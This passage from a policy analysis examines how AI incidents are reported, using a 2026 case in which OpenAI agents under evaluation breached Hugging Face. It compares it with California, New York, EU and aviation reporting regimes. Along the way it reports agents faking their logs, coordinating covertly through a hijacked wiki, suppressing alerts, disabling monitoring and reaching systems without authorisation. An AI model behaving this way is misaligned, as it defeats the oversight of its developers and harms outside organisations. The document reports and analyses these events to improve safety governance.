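This is plainly right for most of the triggers. Nobody died or was injured, and catastrophic harm means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. It is less clear for the last trigger, because that one requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

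KQED reads the exception as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. But according to METR's guide to the law, the exception applies to tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. On that reading, the agents' attempts to fake their own logs could have been reportable, though the state would also have had to decide whether they showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR published its evidence about the logs 16 days after the hearing, so the officials may not have known about it.

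Lawmakers had considered requiring reports of more kinds of incidents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 was narrowed so that some categories cover only incidents that actually cause harm. New York's earlier bill would have covered events that had not yet led to harm, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but the final version uses California's definition. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his previous bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the break-in.

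### What telling the EU set in motion

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities. The notification meant the Commission could ask questions, but it did not trigger an independent investigation or oblige OpenAI to share its lessons with other developers, because the EU rules require neither. The Commission does not seem to have announced any enforcement step over the break-in.

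The EU duty may not have applied. The Next Web points out that the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible as an internal model it never intended to release. This reason for doubt seems weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a less capable model that also took part and that OpenAI did not describe as unreleased. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, after the attack was over.

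Where the duty applies, a signatory to the code sends a first report, then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Future of Life Institute (2025) includes these steps in its assessment of AI companies' safety practices. The Commission has published a reporting template. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

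A second case showed that a duty to report is of little use when the company has not noticed the incident. In the spring, OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI reported this to the Commission too, but outside researchers had found the messages first.

### GovAI's proposals and the industry's objections

GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, published its critique on 18 September. Its author, Zaheed Kara, argues that the public has learned about recent incidents through researchers and voluntary disclosures, which suggests that the reporting rules have large gaps. The brief makes seven recommendations, and each corresponds to something that went wrong, or could have, in the Hugging Face case:

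| GovAI's proposal | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Agents had reached the internet in May, apparently without harming anyone |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The agents were under evaluation, and most ran on an internal model |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | METR came by invitation and on OpenAI's terms |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their developer | Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were |
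| Specify which data developers must keep | Agents had faked parts of their logs |
| Try out legal protection for early, frank reports | California later sued OpenAI |
| Require plans for repairs, check them and share the lessons | OpenAI published plans, but apparently nobody outside has to check them |

Before the break-in, the Frontier Model Forum preferred voluntary channels for many near misses because it feared that broad reporting duties would bury the serious reports. It also argued that vague definitions would make companies' reports hard to compare. It warned against early deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause, because they would produce unreliable reports or place an unrealistic burden on the people writing them.

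The July statements support the Forum's point about causes. OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motive was at best incomplete, and METR needed three visits to reach a better one. But an early report can still be useful if it covers only what the company knows about what happened, when, and which systems may be at risk. Hugging Face would have welcomed a two-line message on 13 July. California and New York both let developers amend a report later, and the EU code's updates serve the same purpose.

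The objection about volume is harder to judge. The Decoder reports that METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An authority could read 44 reports in a week. A duty to report every near miss would produce many more, since a huge number of these agents are running and a log entry can look alarming when nothing is wrong. METR's suggestion avoids most of this trouble by having companies record all such incidents themselves and thoroughly investigate only the worst.

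The Forum also rightly points out that receiving reports does not enable an authority to act on them. California's office may have few people who could have interpreted 1,300 transcripts. That is a reason to hire more of them or bring in outside investigators, but a weak reason to collect less information.

Mission Local reports that since the attack OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53, although it opposed Wiener's earlier bill. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI told Reuters in September that the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. Later that month OpenAI introduced its own framework and disclosed six cases. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that on 23 July members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create federal reporting rules. The bill does not seem to have become law.

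### How aviation learns from near misses

Wei and Heim compare nine reporting systems from industries where mistakes can kill, and discuss what difference it makes whether a regulator or another agency runs the system. The best-known system run by an agency other than the regulator is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to pass the warning to TWA's pilots.

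The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had a reason to avoid it, because the FAA could also suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports.

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and descends 500 feet too low. Another aircraft passes underneath, and nobody is hurt. The report then goes through these steps:

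1. The pilot describes the mistake to NASA on a form that has a separate strip for their name and contact details.
2. At least two analysts read the report. They may phone the pilot with questions, and they look first for dangers that need attention immediately.
3. NASA returns the strip to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes or blurs details, such as the exact date, that could identify the people involved.
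4. If the FAA discovers the mistake from radar records, the pilot can produce the receipt. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence.
5. NASA alerts whoever can remove the danger, such as an airport or a manufacturer. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of reports without names.

The immunity applies only if the pilot sent the report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no FAA violation in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish the pilot, but it may act on evidence from elsewhere.

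The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Nobody can tell from the reports how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary and some people probably report mainly for the immunity. NASA also cannot order repairs.

### Singapore's proposal and the difficulty of hiding six companies

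On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, modelled on aviation. He made the proposal at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, hosted by Norway and Finland. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what information to share. They would then test ways to collect and exchange that information securely, and consider a wider system only after learning what works.

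Wong wants to include near misses that existing laws do not cover. As of early December, no country seems to have announced a start date, and published accounts of the proposal do not mention a neutral holder or immunity.

Removing names works well for pilots because there are so many of them. Suppose that every detail left in a report rules out half of the remaining candidates. The number of details needed to identify one candidate among N is then about

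k = log₂ N.

Identifying one of the more than 800,000 licensed pilots in the US takes about 20 details, while identifying one of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum takes three. A report that mentioned a hacking test, an unreleased model and a victim that hosts AI models would have pointed to OpenAI within minutes. An editor could replace these details with "some agents cooperated without permission", but then other developers would not know what to look for.

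Employees would be easier to keep anonymous than companies, because the largest AI developers have thousands of them. Someone on the OpenAI team that noticed the agent in late May could have written to a neutral body, and might have stayed anonymous even if everyone guessed the company. That person would still have been less protected than a pilot who reports to NASA, because perhaps only a dozen people knew what the team had seen, and their employer could investigate each of them. SB 53 already provides a channel for certain employees to report dangers, but those reports can reach the attorney general, who, unlike NASA, can sue the company.

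Wong's proposal may better suit the governments and businesses that use AI models, which he pointed out also encounter failures and near misses. Thousands of hospitals and banks use the same few models, so a hospital could name the model in its report and still be well hidden if it were identified only as "a hospital in Europe". The developer and the other hospitals would then learn of the fault.

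Immunity would also need rethinking, because a company that tests agents with weak safeguards has usually made a decision, rather than an individual's mistake like a pilot mishearing an instruction. Aviation's rules would probably not have protected the break-in, because it did real damage to somebody else. The unauthorised internet access in May is much closer to what ASRS protects. The National Transportation Safety Board can also investigate aviation accidents without the airline's permission, and an anonymous reporting system would not give AI an equivalent investigator.

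NASA receives 100,000 reports a year, so its analysts can see when pilots keep misreading the same chart. An AI incident-reporting system that received 50 a year would have to learn from individual cases, as METR did, and would need far more detail about each one.

### What other developers could use

An ordinary software flaw was the part of the record shared most effectively. It went through coordinated disclosure, and the vendor's customers can install a fix without knowing anything about AI agents.

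The lessons about the agents did not appear in full until 26 August, but several are specific enough to act on. The agents had 898 test tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Other developers can check their own tests for tasks that may be impossible, and reward agents for stopping when they meet one.

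OpenAI also had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring. Still, switching on an existing monitor is an easy step to take. Under the new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

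In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But other developers can't simply copy that setup when they test how well their models can hack. OpenAI had removed safeguards on purpose to measure this, and a test with all of them in place might underestimate the danger.

When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. It published a fuller account, which Fortune (2026) describes as 23 pages long, at the end of July.

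OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 of the more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning in the private version, and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. It has also kept the internal model private, which is sensible, but the lack of access to the training data is a greater loss to other developers. OpenAI believes that its agents learned to contact one another because it had trained models to work in teams, but nobody outside the company can check this. Other companies also train agents to work in teams, and each would have to repeat the experiment on its own models to find out whether they carry the same risk.

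Publicity itself may have encouraged other companies to report incidents. After OpenAI's statement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. They might have done so anyway, but a rival's admission gives engineers a reason to search their old logs and makes it less embarrassing to report what they find.

### California's lawsuit

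On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. The suit asks a judge to declare this conduct a public nuisance, order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from it. The state began its investigation after the attack and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

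OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Bonta has already used some of OpenAI's openness against it by citing the company's October disclosure that agents inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that disclosures can be used this way. McGregor described this conflict between frankness and liability, and GovAI's proposed legal protection is meant to reduce it.

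Complete protection would be a mistake, because a company could then escape responsibility for almost anything by confessing quickly. Aviation's narrower rule could be adapted so that the state could not use a protected report as evidence but could still prove its case by other means. The court has not ruled on California's claims. If the case goes ahead, the state may be able to demand internal records of what OpenAI's staff did with the warning in late May, which METR had agreed to leave out.
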